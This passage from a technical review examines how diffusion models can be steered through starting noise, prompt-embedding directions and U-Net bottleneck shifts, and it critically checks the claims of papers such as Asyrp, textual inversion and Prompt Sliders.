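The seed still matters when a prompt names the subject, and Chen and colleagues cite Xu, Zhang and Shi's *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2025) for systematic effects of seeds in text-to-image models. In *Beyond Randomness*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the seed's own contribution by running SDXL with an empty prompt, and seed 43 gave something like an architectural floor plan. They then reused the seeds with prompts that matched or contradicted these images. In their examples, matching prompts gave better pictures with sounder structure. In FLUX, a diffusion transformer, and Wan, a video model, the structure of the output depended less on the seed, but its quality still varied with how well the prompt matched what the seed produced on its own.

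The researchers chose these example images and give no count of how often the pattern holds. The images fit Schaerf's judgement that the noise affects composition, but they don't establish how strongly.

Adding n independent arrays of standard Gaussian noise and dividing by √n produces noise with the same distribution as a single array. The sum has variance n, and dividing by √n brings the variance back to 1. Yan and colleagues also claim that this procedure erases unwanted meaning from the noise, but on average a model cannot do better with the result than with an ordinary new seed. Any general improvement must come from the other half of their method, which adds the network's own noise predictions to the starting array.

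The same arithmetic clarifies what happens on a path between two seeds. A straight line is a poor choice, because the midpoint of two independent noise arrays has a variance of only 1/2. In Stable Diffusion, a noise array of 16,384 values has a length very close to √16,384 = 128, and random draws rarely differ from this by more than 2. The midpoint of a straight line has a length of about 90, far from any noise on which the network was trained. Song and colleagues therefore used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc:

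x(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)φ) / sin φ] · x + [sin(λφ) / sin φ] · y

Here x and y are the two noise arrays, φ is the angle between them, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Independent arrays of this size are almost perpendicular, so each has a weight of about 0.707 halfway along the arc. The squares of these weights add up to 1, which keeps the variance at 1.

Staniszewski and colleagues paired 20,000 noise arrays, generated images at seven points along the arc between each pair, and found that image quality, measured by FID, was the same at all seven. Quality had to stay the same because every point on an arc between two random seeds is itself distributed like a random seed. The result shows that the noise space is dense, in Schaerf's terms, but it is no evidence that the space is organised so that the midpoint of an arc produces an image halfway in meaning between the images at its ends.

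When the experiment used inverted noise, quality and variety both declined towards the middle of the arcs between arrays. Inverted arrays share the departures from Gaussian noise described above, so the points between them are no longer guaranteed to resemble Gaussian noise. Replacing the first 4 per cent of the inversion steps with random noise reduced the problem.

### Why optimising the noise distorts the image

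A user who wants a particular attribute can look for a seed that already yields it or alter a given seed until it does. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for improving the initial noise into these two groups and identifies a weakness in each.

Searching for a suitable seed keeps the noise Gaussian but can take many attempts. If one seed in 1,000 yields the required combination of objects, finding one with 95 per cent probability requires about 3,000 attempts and a reliable way to score the results. The successful seed will also normally produce a completely different picture, which is fine for someone who wants a good image of a red cube on a blue sphere but useless for making one particular face smile.

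The optimiser alters the noise by gradient descent. It works back through every denoising step to compute how a score for the finished image depends on each value of x_T, then changes the values to raise the score. This procedure does not keep the array typical of Gaussian noise. Fixing the array's length at 128 is not enough, because an array in which every value equals 1 has exactly that length but looks like no random draw. Training constrained the network's behaviour only on arrays whose noise was independent from one position to the next. The inversion experiments show that much smaller departures from Gaussian noise also matter. When Staniszewski and colleagues edited images with a new prompt in DeepFloyd IF, a CLIP measure of how well the change followed the text fell from 0.776 to 0.676 when they replaced the original noise with its inverted version.

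Optimising for a CLIP score can itself distort an image. When Wang and colleagues optimised an image's pixels directly until CLIP scored it as close to a prompt, the result had roughly the right structure but also high-frequency artefacts and unnatural colours. Optimising x_T pushes the image towards the same flaws, and the denoising network limits them only while the noise remains of a kind it can handle. This is a plausible explanation for the distorted images that Kwon and colleagues mention, although none of these studies measures how much of the distortion comes from the score and how much from unusual noise.

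Wang and colleagues try to avoid both difficulties by first optimising a clean latent and then adding noise to it up to the last step:

x_T = √(α_T) · x* + √(1 − α_T) · ε

where x* is the optimised latent. They state that the result still follows the standard normal distribution. Strictly, it can do so and carry the prompt's meaning only to the extent that it does neither perfectly. If α_T were zero, x* would drop out and the result would be an ordinary seed. With Stable Diffusion's schedule x* remains at almost 7 per cent, so a method of this kind can succeed there because of the same leftover signal that causes the brightness problem.

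Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. Rotating the whole array as a vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so before a network acts on it, no region of noise can have more to do with smiling than any other. Even in a model with only two possible outcomes, the network and the sampling rule would determine which noise leads to which outcome. In the digit experiment, changing the sampling rule alone was enough to make the seeds unreadable. If a probe can read an attribute from x_T, that is therefore because of how the weights and the sampler turn x_T into an image.

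## Directions in the prompt embedding

Unlike the starting noise, a prompt has meaning before any network processes it. Adding the word "old" to a prompt can make a generated face older, but words allow only coarse changes, because no series of phrases leads gradually from "person" to "old person". Researchers have therefore looked for directions in the prompt embedding that they can add in any amount to strengthen or weaken an attribute. Their experiments also provide evidence about which tokens carry an attribute, and whether the meaning in Stable Diffusion's images comes from the text encoder or the U-Net.

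### From words to keys and values

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces the prompt "A photo of dog" through the CLIP text encoder. A tokenizer replaces each word with its number in a fixed dictionary, adds begin-of-text and end-of-text markers around the words, and pads the sequence to 77 tokens. A table then supplies one vector for each token, and a transformer, a stack of attention layers, mixes information between the vectors to produce the prompt embedding.

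An edit can therefore come before or after the transformer. Changing a word's vector beforehand can affect many rows of the embedding, while changing one row afterward leaves the other rows unchanged.

CLIP's text transformer has a causal mask, so each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The row of the embedding for "person" can therefore contain the age in "an old person" but not in "a person who is old". The begin-of-text row is the same for every prompt, and the end-of-text and padding rows can contain information from the whole prompt.

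Each cross-attention layer computes its keys and values from the embedding c as K = cW_K and V = cW_V. Suppose an edit adds a vector Δ to row j of the embedding. In a single layer, the information that an image position receives then changes by

a′_j · ΔW_V + Σ_i (a′_i − a_i) · v_i

where a_i and a′_i are the position's attention weights for token i before and after the edit, and v_i is the token's original value. The first term is large only where the image attends strongly to token j. If "woman" has a weight of 0.3 on a face and 0.01 on the sofa behind it, this term is 30 times as strong on the face. An edit to one row can thus be local without any mask over the image. The second term arises because the edit also changes the token's key, which redistributes attention among all the tokens. Self-attention can then carry both changes to any part of the picture.

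### Subtracting two prompts

The easiest direction to compute is the difference between the embeddings of two contrasting prompts:

d = E(prompt₊) − E(prompt₋)

where E is the text encoder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, tried this while looking for a way to keep Stable Diffusion from producing nude or biased images. One of their pairs is "a person wearing clothes" and "a person". Adding such differences did change nudity or gender, but the images also departed from the originals in other respects.

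The causal mask may be one reason. Both prompts begin with "a person", so their rows for those tokens are identical and the difference is zero. In the next row, the subtraction compares "wearing" with the end-of-text marker. The resulting direction does not change the noun's row, and it mixes the attribute with the difference between a word and a marker.

Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, avoid this problem by putting the attribute before the noun and subtracting only the noun's rows:

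Δe = E("an old person")[person] − E("a young person")[person]

They average the result over many pairs of prompts and add α · Δe to the row of the noun they want to change. In "a photo of a woman standing next to a man", this can age the woman without changing the man. A direction for the price of a vehicle also worked, though it turned a car around and changed the size of a bike. The method cannot find a direction for "wearing a colorful outfit", because those words follow the noun and cannot affect its row.

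In another experiment, they took one image with its caption and optimised a change to the whole embedding so that the model reconstructed the image better. They then kept only the change to the noun's row, which preserved most of the effect on that subject and barely altered the rest of the picture. The change learned for "woman" affected lips, eyebrows, make-up and hair. Adding it to "man" in another prompt had similar effects without altering the man's gender. This is some evidence for a global direction, at least among people. Larger changes had less orderly effects, and the image sometimes altered abruptly over a short stretch of the path. Schaerf's picture of a room, halfway between two unrelated prompts, is an extreme case of this.

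Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, measured 700 straight paths between prompts, such as the one from "Person" to "Old person". They kept the noise fixed, generated images at equal steps along each path and computed each image's CLIP vector. The average cosine between consecutive steps in CLIP space was −0.47, whereas a straight path would give 1. They conclude that a straight line in the diffusion model's space is strongly curved in CLIP's. But if the CLIP vectors were scattered at random around a fixed point, the expected cosine would be about −0.5. The result therefore looks more like jitter between neighbouring images than a smooth curve, which is a reason to distrust CLIP scores for small edits.

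### Singular vectors of one prompt

Yu and colleagues also looked for directions within the embedding of a single prompt. They treat it as a matrix e and apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size:

e = UΣVᵀ

Each pattern combines a left singular vector u, with one number per token, and a right singular vector v, with one number per column. Its size is the singular value σ. The edited embedding is

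e + P(e · v) for a right singular vector, or e + P(u · e) for a left one

where P copies the resulting column or row until it has the shape of e. With the prompt "A photo of car" and a fixed seed, the first right singular vector gave a range of cars from outdated to sporty. Yu and colleagues report that almost all singular vectors had a meaning of this kind.

The formula has a consequence that they do not discuss. Since e · v = σu, editing with a right singular vector adds the same number to all 768 entries of a token's row. Every token therefore moves along the same line whichever right singular vector the user picks, and the choice only affects how far each token moves. Editing with a left singular vector adds the row σvᵀ to all 77 tokens, which moves them in the direction of v.

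It is also unclear why this calculation would find the age of a car. The decomposition summarises the words, markers and padding of one prompt, without comparing it to a prompt for another kind of car. Yu and colleagues point out that singular vectors are perpendicular and preserve as much of the matrix's variance as possible, but neither property concerns cars. Their evidence is a set of example images. A large change in an arbitrary direction might also turn one car into another, so a fair test would compare singular vectors with random vectors of the same size and then try each vector on other prompts.

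### Optimising a vector

Textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced, learns a new word from three to five pictures of, say, a particular teapot. The method puts a placeholder word in neutral phrases such as "A photo of S*". It then adjusts the placeholder's vector v so that the frozen model predicts the noise in the pictures as well as possible:

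v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c(y, v))‖²

Here y is the phrase, c(y, v) is the prompt embedding when the placeholder has vector v, and E averages over pictures, phrases, steps and noise draws. The optimisation starts from the vector of a rough description, such as "cat", and takes 5,000 steps. The learned word captured details that human captions of up to 30 words missed, such as the coloured pattern on a teapot, and it also worked in new sentences.

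Gal and colleagues showed that one vector can control a great deal of what a model generates, including things for which no word exists. But the vector represents a whole object, such as a teapot, and there is no reason to expect that doubling it would double its effect on the image.

Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, adapted the method to attributes. They replace the true noise in the training objective with a combination of the model's own predictions:

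ε_target = ε_θ(x_t, c) + αη · Σ_p [ε_θ(x_t, c₊, p) − ε_θ(x_t, c₋, p)]

The prompt c is neutral, c₊ and c₋ describe more and less of the attribute, and η is a fixed scale. The sum runs over properties p that the edit should preserve, such as race or gender. For a smile, the bracket would contain the difference between the noise predicted for a smiling person and for an unsmiling one. The new word's vector is multiplied by the same α before it enters the prompt. During training, α varies at random between 0 and 3, so that larger multiples come to produce stronger effects. A finished slider has only 768 numbers. If an attribute is hard to describe, such as the shape of an eyebrow, a pair of images can replace the contrasting prompts.

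Sliders trained with SDXL also worked in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which share a text encoder with SDXL. In version 1.5, images had an average CLIP score of 23.97 with the transferred sliders, 23.93 with sliders trained on that version and 21.36 with none. The learned word evidently depends little on the particular U-Net, just as the ordinary word "smiling" works in both models. At high strength, a slider can also change a person's pose and surroundings. Sridhar and Vasconcelos found that this problem was worse for curly hair than for age.

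Li and colleagues learn a vector d for the whole embedding, trained so that the model's prediction for "a person" plus d matches an exaggerated prediction for "a male person". Baumann and colleagues use nearly the same training target, but add their learned vector only to the noun's row of the text encoder's output. They compared learned directions with directions found by subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's. The two performed about equally well when strengthening an attribute. When weakening it, the subtracted directions altered the rest of the image more for the same change in the attribute. *Text Slider* instead finds low-rank directions inside the text encoder.

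All of these methods require someone to name the attribute or supply pictures of it. Skierś and colleagues look for attributes that nobody has named. They generate 10,000 images from a prompt such as "A picture of cat" and repeatedly choose two of them, i and j. They add noise to image i, let the model predict the clean version, and compute how the vector e of the word "cat" would have to change to bring the prediction closer to image j:

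g = ∇_e ‖x̂_0(x_t^(i), e) − x_0^(j)‖² = 2Jᵀ (x̂_0 − x_0^(j))

The matrix J describes how the prediction responds to small changes in e. Multiplying the difference between the images by the transpose of J gives a gradient that excludes anything this word's vector cannot influence. The method collects 10,000 of these gradients and extracts their main directions with either principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which the gradients vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each gradient from a few learned vectors. Adding a multiple of one direction to e edits the image. With the word "elf", one direction might lead to Christmas helpers and another to armoured warriors.

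To check the method, they trained a small model on pictures of coloured shapes, for which they knew how many directions should matter. Squares varied only in colour (three dimensions), triangles in colour and size (four), and circles in colour, size and position (six). The method estimated 3, 4 and 8 dimensions respectively, and the directions it found covered between 93.9 and 96.8 per cent of the true ones. Moving along the two surplus directions for circles changed the image six to nine times as much as moving in random directions, so the model had apparently learned to respond to them, though they corresponded to nothing in the training data.

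In a fast version of SDXL, principal component analysis kept 65 to 95 directions per word, out of 2,048 dimensions. In the large model, edits along these directions changed images by 0.22 to 0.29 on DreamSim, another learned measure of visual difference, compared with only 0.07 to 0.10 for random directions of the same length. Some gap is inevitable because gradients by construction point to where the model is sensitive, so the small number of directions that stand out is the more interesting result.

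Some directions appear to be meaningful. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, identified the concept's own attributes as the main difference in over 96 per cent of 300 image pairs. Other directions had no visible effect or produced chaotic textures, and strong edits to one subject sometimes altered another.

### Why a new word changes the layout

With the same seed and DDIM sampling, Yu and colleagues changed "A photo of dog" to "A photo of cat" and got a completely different composition. One reason is that the text encoder's causal mask lets a word influence its own row of the embedding and every later row. Counting the begin-of-text marker as row 0, "dog" is in row 4, so replacing it can change rows 4 to 76, which is 73 of the 77 rows. The other reason is that the prompt acts from the first step, when the model lays out the scene. Guidance multiplies the effect of the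 new prompt, and each later step starts from a latent that already differs.

Yu and colleagues limited unwanted changes to the image by taking only row 4 from the cat prompt's embedding and the other rows from the dog prompt's. In their examples, this turned the dog into a cat but kept the layout and background, and mixing the two versions of row 4 produced intermediate animals. They then optimised how much of each row to take from either prompt, using an objective that favoured a match with the new text and penalised changes to the image. The result was close to replacing only row 4.

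An edit to one row can still affect the whole scene. Baumann and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a beautiful woman sitting on a sofa in her flat" and added their age direction only to "woman". The sofa and the plants on the shelves also changed. Leaving the direction out of the first few steps substantially reduced these side effects for the same change in age. But Skierś and colleagues found that their gradients were largest at the noisiest steps, so delaying the edit loses part of the prompt's influence. An edit meant to change a body's outline probably needs those early steps.

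Prompt-to-Prompt is another way to reduce unrelated changes. As *FreeSliders* (2025) describes it, the method first generates an image from a neutral prompt and stores its attention maps. It then starts again from the same noise with a prompt such as "a smiling person" and blends the stored maps into the new run. It can also restrict changes to the region where a chosen word receives attention. Baumann and colleagues combined it with their directions and reduced unrelated changes further, but this doubled the computation needed for sampling. The method can also preserve too much of the original image. In the *FreeSliders* tests, some concepts left the image practically unchanged at every slider setting.

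### Which tokens carry the attribute

The experiments with "person" and "cat" suggest that the noun's own row matters most. The cat experiment is stronger evidence because the end-of-text and padding rows still came from a prompt about a dog. An adjective's own row also affects the image. Yu and colleagues made the doll in "My fluffy bunny doll" more or less fluffy by multiplying the row for "fluffy" by different factors, and they controlled the curl in "An elderly woman with curly hair" in the same way.

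The noun looked less important when they masked rows instead. Masking any single row of Stable Diffusion 1.4's prompt embedding, except the begin-of-text row, left the overall content intact. The begin-of-text row is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about the picture, but the model fails without it, probably because it was always present in training.

Yu and colleagues then masked rows 1 to 5 of "A photo of dog", which by the count above are the four words and the end-of-text marker, and the model still generated a dog. When they extended the mask to row 11, the dog disappeared. Masking rows 40 to 76 made little difference. The first few padding rows must therefore hold enough information to generate a dog. In another example, replacing all the padding rows with those of a style description turned a waterfall into a cartoon while preserving its structure, so Yu and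 colleagues associate the words' rows with content and the padding with style. However, the masking results show that the padding also carries content.

*Padding Tone* (2025) gives a different answer for related models. It replaces either the prompt's rows or its padding rows with "clean" rows from a prompt that consists only of padding, using 500 prompts with ten seeds each. The table gives the KID between the resulting images and those from the full embedding. Like FID, KID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower means closer.

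| Model | Text encoder | Prompt rows kept | Padding rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Latent diffusion model (LDM) | trained with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted with LoRA | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, the prompt's rows alone reproduced the images almost perfectly, and the padding alone was nearly useless. In LLaMA-UNet, which pairs a language model with a U-Net, the padding alone did better than the words. Most of its information was in the first fifth of the padding, and the CLIP score fell from 0.30 there to 0.23 and 0.17 in the next two fifths. Training the encoder for image generation seems to teach it to use the spare places. (In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose attention layers also update the text vectors, padding can acquire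 information during denoising.)

Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has a frozen encoder, so its padding should have been useless as well. The two studies agree that removing padding does little harm but disagree on whether padding alone is enough. Besides using a different model, Yu and colleagues use a simpler prompt, "A photo of dog", while the prompts in *Padding Tone* include Paddington typing beside a steaming cup of coffee. A few padding rows might well encode "dog" and still fail to specify such a scene. Yu and colleagues also rely on selected images, whereas *Padding Tone* averages across 5,000.

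The evidence on the end-of-text marker is weaker. *Padding Tone* reports that SDXL's main image areas attend strongly only to the prompt's words and this marker. But a high attention weight does not show what the marker's row contributes.

These disagreements are less surprising if the embedding contains several copies of the same information. Masking one copy then has little effect, although changing that copy may still control the image. A masking test can therefore underestimate a row's influence, and a successful edit to the noun's row doesn't show that the attribute is present only there.

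### Does the meaning come from CLIP?

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) uses probes to compare the text encoder with the U-Net. The data cover 1,000 concrete nouns, such as "bear", and 229 attributes phrased as questions, such as "is it dangerous?" At least three people rated every noun on every attribute from 1 to 5, and the probes are trained to predict the median rating.

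Each noun served as a one-word prompt. The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 50 times per noun, with 50 DDIM steps each time, and recorded the output of CLIP's layers as well as the bottleneck and the output of the U-Net at every step. For each attribute and each of these places, they trained a separate linear probe,

ŷ = xᵀβ + c

where x is the recorded state after principal component analysis has reduced its size. They used ridge regression, which adds the penalty α · βᵀβ to the squared error to keep the weights small. The probes trained on 800 nouns and predicted the ratings of the other 200, and the researchers rotated the groups so that every noun was tested once.

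Most attributes were readable almost everywhere. Even on the final latent, 99.74 per cent of the probes beat chance in a test that shuffled the ratings. At CLIP's output, only four attributes failed the test in any group of nouns: being a person, having a specific gender, having feathers and being dense. Nearly all nouns have the same rating for the first three, so a probe has little to learn from.

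The average error was lowest at CLIP's last layer, where it was significantly lower than anywhere in the U-Net. At every denoising step, the bottleneck had a lower error than the U-Net's output. The bottleneck's error stayed nearly constant over the steps, while the output's error rose at first and then levelled off. Non-physical attributes, such as "do you love it?", were easier to predict than spatial ones, such as "does it have corners?", even in the U-Net. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP determines the human-like meaning and that the diffusion process acts as a visual decoder for it.

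They also compared how attributes relate to one another. Two attributes count as entangled in the probes if their weight vectors β are significantly similar or opposite, and entangled for humans if the same holds for their ratings. (Elsewhere, entanglement means that an edit aimed at one attribute changes another.)

| Place | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only for humans | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
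| CLIP layers | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| Bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

Braunstein and colleagues take this as further support for their claim that CLIP's representation is the most human-like, since CLIP separates attributes that are entangled in the later stages. But agreement with the human ratings is highest at the U-Net's output, which fits poorly with that claim. The increase in entanglement may also come from the method. The CLIP probes have about 120 weights each, while those for the output have between 1,550 and 1,950, and longer vectors pass a shuffling test at lower similarity. By a rough calculation, the threshold is a cosine of 0.15 with 120 weights and 0.04 with 1,750, so more pairs would count as entangled at the output even if nothing else differed.

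The main result has a similar problem, because the ratings describe nouns rather than individual images. All 50 pictures of a bear have the same rating for "is it white?", whether the seed produces a polar bear or a brown one. A U-Net state that correctly encodes white fur in one picture therefore adds to the probe's error. CLIP's output is the same for all 50 runs, so it avoids this problem. A probe can also succeed without any information about the animal in the picture, if the state identifies the noun and places it near similar nouns. For example, it can rate an unseen "wolf" as dangerous because "wolf" is close to "bear". Testing on new nouns rules out memorisation but doesn't rule out this use of similarity between nouns.

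CLIP also has an advantage that no U-Net could overcome. The sampler draws the starting noise without regard to the noun, so any information about the noun in the U-Net has come through the prompt embedding. If Y is a noun's rating, then

I(U-Net state; Y) ≤ I(prompt embedding; Y)

A linear probe could still have done better on the U-Net if the network had arranged the information more conveniently. The probe did not do better, but this finding concerns only noun-level properties, not attributes that vary between images with the same prompt.

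The bottleneck's good results are also weak evidence that the model represents meaning there. Braunstein and colleagues note that the U-Net's first half contains cross-attention layers, so CLIP's features enter the network before the bottleneck. The nearly constant error supports this reading, because at the first step the latent is pure noise and only the prompt specifies which object to draw.

Diffusion models can learn meaning without CLIP, as models with no text encoder show most clearly. Kwon and colleagues added smiles at the bottleneck of face models that take no prompt and were trained only on images, although CLIP guided the edits. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge such models but leave them to future work because nobody has yet rated the attributes of suitable images.

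Even in a text-to-image model, the U-Net adds associations of its own. When Baumann and colleagues made the woman on the sofa older, they changed a single row of the prompt embedding and left the row for "sofa" unchanged. The sofa in the image still changed, so the link between her age and her sofa must lie in the U-Net's weights.

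## Directions in the U-Net bottleneck

A face model that takes no prompt can't be edited by changing words, and altering its starting noise tends to distort the picture. Kwon and colleagues therefore edited the network's activations, keeping the weights frozen and adding a vector to the U-Net's bottleneck during roughly the first half of sampling. In their examples, one such vector made many different faces smile, as a global, linear direction should. They also argued that the edit works only with a modified sampling rule. Later papers still repeat this argument, so it needs checking.

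### How the edit works

With σ_t = 0, the DDIM step given earlier has two parts:

x_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1}) · P(ε) + D(ε)

P(ε) is the predicted clean image x̂_0, and D(ε) = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε is the noise added back. Both parts normally use the same noise prediction. Kwon and colleagues change it in P only:

x_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1}) · P(ε_θ(x_t | Δh_t)) + D(ε_θ(x_t))

Here ε_θ(x_t | Δh_t) is the network's output with the shift Δh_t added to the bottleneck. The U-Net must run twice per step, with and without the shift. Kwon and colleagues call this procedure the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

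To find a shift, they minimise

L = λ_CLIP · L_direction + λ_recon · |P_edit − P_source|

L_direction is the directional CLIP loss described earlier. It compares the edited and unedited predictions of the clean image at the current step, so training does not need to backpropagate through the whole sampling chain. The second term penalises every difference between the two predictions. For a smile edit, the two terms are weighted 0.8 and about 2.7.

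Optimising a separate Δh_t for every step required many iterations and a carefully chosen learning rate. Kwon and colleagues instead trained a small network, f_t(h_t), with two convolution layers. It receives the current bottleneck h_t and the step number and outputs Δh_t. Training it on 1,000 images, with 40 sampling steps, took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only while the main content of the image is still forming. They stop when the LPIPS distance between the original image and the clean image predicted at the current step has fallen to about 0.33, or somewhat lower if the two texts differ a lot. Steps count down from 1,000. A smile edit ends at step 513, a change to Pixar style at step 446, and a change to a Frida Kahlo self-portrait at step 321. Ordinary DDIM sampling follows. For faces, the sampler also adds fresh noise from step 167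 onwards, which sharpens fine detail.

### Do ordinary shifts cancel?

Kwon and colleagues justify the asymmetric update with a theorem. Suppose an edit changes the noise prediction by Δε. A higher noise estimate lowers P and raises D, so the two changes partly offset each other. Under the ordinary update, x_{t−1} changes by k_t · Δε, where

k_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) − √(α_{t−1}) · √(1 − α_t) / √(α_t)

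This factor is close to zero when consecutive noise levels are close together. Kwon and colleagues therefore conclude that a shift in both parts leaves the finished image practically unchanged. When they added random noise to the prediction in both parts, the resulting image looked identical to the ordinary reconstruction.

The algebra is correct for one step. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and 1,000 steps, k_t is about −0.005 halfway through sampling, while the asymmetric update multiplies the same Δε by about −0.97. But the sampler takes hundreds of steps, and small changes can add up. Let r_t = √((1 − α_t) / α_t), the ratio of noise strength to image strength. Dividing the DDIM step by √(α_{t−1}) gives

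x_{t−1} / √(α_{t−1}) = x_t / √(α_t) + (r_{t−1} − r_t) · ε

If Δε stays constant from step a to a later step b, the changes at each step add up to (r_b − r_a) · Δε, ignoring how the network reacts to its altered input. This total does not depend on the number of steps. Halfway through a 50-step run, k_t is about −0.11, roughly twenty times as large as in a 1,000-step run, which offsets the smaller number of steps.

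Classifier-free guidance is a clear counterexample to the theorem's conclusion. Its formula can be rewritten as

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, c) + (s − 1) · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

so guidance adds a shift to the ordinary prediction, and the sampler uses the result in both P and D. If such shifts cancelled, a guidance scale of 7.5 would produce nearly the same picture as a scale of 1. In practice it changes the picture strongly.

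The same holds for sound. *Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion* (Manor and Michaeli, 2024) shifted the output of an audio diffusion model along the directions in which the clean recording was most uncertain. Its derivation includes the shift's effect on both parts of the update and gives a small net factor at each step, much like k_t. The edits still removed a singer from a recording or changed a melody.

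Random noise was probably a poor choice for the demonstration, because the network is trained to remove noise and can clean up a random disturbance in later steps. A disturbance that resembles part of a picture is more likely to survive.

Haas and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, tested the matter directly by adding bottleneck shifts under the ordinary update. This needs one run of the U-Net per step instead of two. Once they had adjusted the size of the shift, the edits looked very similar to those with the asymmetric update. They conclude that the asymmetry merely amplifies an edit. From the formulas above, the amplification is

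r_t / (r_t − r_{t−1})

which is about 5.5 at the start of a 50-step run and 9.7 halfway through. (Haas and colleagues mostly used the sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. For small steps, an ordinary shift has about twice as much effect there as in DDIM, which made their task somewhat easier.)

The amplification also explains why Kwon and colleagues, after training with 40 steps, multiply each shift by 40/1,000 when they sample with 1,000 steps. An asymmetric shift has nearly the same effect at a small step as at a large one, so without this scaling its total effect would grow with the number of steps.

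The theorem is therefore no reason to think that semantic editing requires an asymmetric update. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2023) nevertheless repeats the claim that ordinary bottleneck shifts have a negligible effect, and *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives cancellation as the reason for changing only P.

### One shift for every face

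Kwon and colleagues claim that the same shift has the same effect on every image, and that this effect is proportional to the shift's size. They also claim that shifts for different attributes can be added together, that shifting does not reduce image quality, and that roughly the same shift works at every step.

Results from the trained network f_t alone cannot show that the same shift works on different images, because f_t computes a new shift from each image's bottleneck. A more relevant test averaged the shifts from 20 images and applied the average to other images. For attributes that were common in the training data, the results were almost identical to those from f_t. Averaging over the editing steps as well, to get one vector for all images and steps, gave similar results, with occasional small differences in features such as hair. For attributes outside the training data, the average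 shift matched f_t less closely. The shift at each step also drifted further from the overall average as sampling went on.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated both kinds of averaging with directions they had found by a different method. In their examples, the averaged vectors again had nearly the same effect on photographs of faces as the individual vectors.

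As evidence of proportional scaling, Kwon and colleagues show series of faces edited with gradually increasing multiples of a shift. Negative multiples also worked, although f_t had never been trained on them. They could also add shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" in pairs or all together, and Haas and colleagues combined changes of expression, pose, age and glasses in one face. These results are example images, with no measurement of how much a smile, for instance, grows with the shift, so they support a gradual and orderly effect better than a strictly linear one.

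The evidence is mixed on how random shifts affect image quality. Kwon and colleagues added random vectors as large as a shift that adds a smile, and the image changed only slightly. Vectors three times as large gave varied but still realistic images. Haas and colleagues also saw only minor changes from small random vectors, but the image deteriorated rapidly when they increased the scale. The two teams used different updates, so their shift sizes are not directly comparable.

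Zhang and colleagues compared the FID of images with and without random multiples of their learned directions. It rose from 8.96 to 9.21 for anime faces and from 15.79 to 16.70 for photographs of faces, and fell from 13.24 to 12.65 for dogs. These differences are small, but Zhang and colleagues had trained the directions against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones. The result shows that bottleneck edits can preserve quality, but doesn't show that they do so without such training.

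### Is the bottleneck better than other layers?

Kwon and colleagues also compared shifting the bottleneck features with shifting the noise prediction directly. They optimised a shift Δε_t in the noise prediction to make one face smile, again using the asymmetric update, but the same shift distorted other faces. Random shifts of the same size distorted the image severely.

This is a weak test of whether the bottleneck is special. A shift Δε changes the predicted clean image by

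−√(1 − α_t) / √(α_t) · Δε

which halfway through sampling is 3.4 times Δε with the sign reversed. A random Δε therefore puts random speckle into the predicted picture, and a fixed Δε adds the same pattern of pixels to every face, wherever its mouth happens to be. A bottleneck shift first passes through the enlarging half of the U-Net, which also receives features of the current face through the skip connections and can fit the smile to that face. Many internal layers would share this advantage over the output.

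Kwon and colleagues also trained f_t at other layers of the U-Net. The attribute was easiest to control from the bottleneck, which is layer 8 in their numbering. The neighbouring layers, 7 and 9, also allowed the desired changes, but good training settings for them were difficult to find. Edits at layers 1 to 6 hardly changed the image, and edits at layers after 9 produced severe artefacts.

### Comparison with retraining the model

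The table shows how often participants in the user study described earlier chose Asyrp over DiffusionCLIP, the retraining method. It separates the results by question and adds those for churches.

| Images and edits | Quality | Natural attribute change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, attributes in the training data | 98.36% | 88.13% | 94.92% |
| Faces, attributes outside the training data | 71.56% | 59.84% | 63.13% |
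| Churches | 73.19% | 71.81% | 76.81% |

The difference between the two rows for faces may come partly from the DiffusionCLIP models used for comparison. Kwon and colleagues used published models for "Pixar" and "Neanderthal", in the second row, but trained their own for "smiling" and "sad", in the first, because DiffusionCLIP's developers had published none for those attributes. They tried to tune their models carefully, but Asyrp's 95 per cent win against them is still less impressive than it looks. The fresh noise that Asyrp adds in its last steps may also have contributed to its quality scores.

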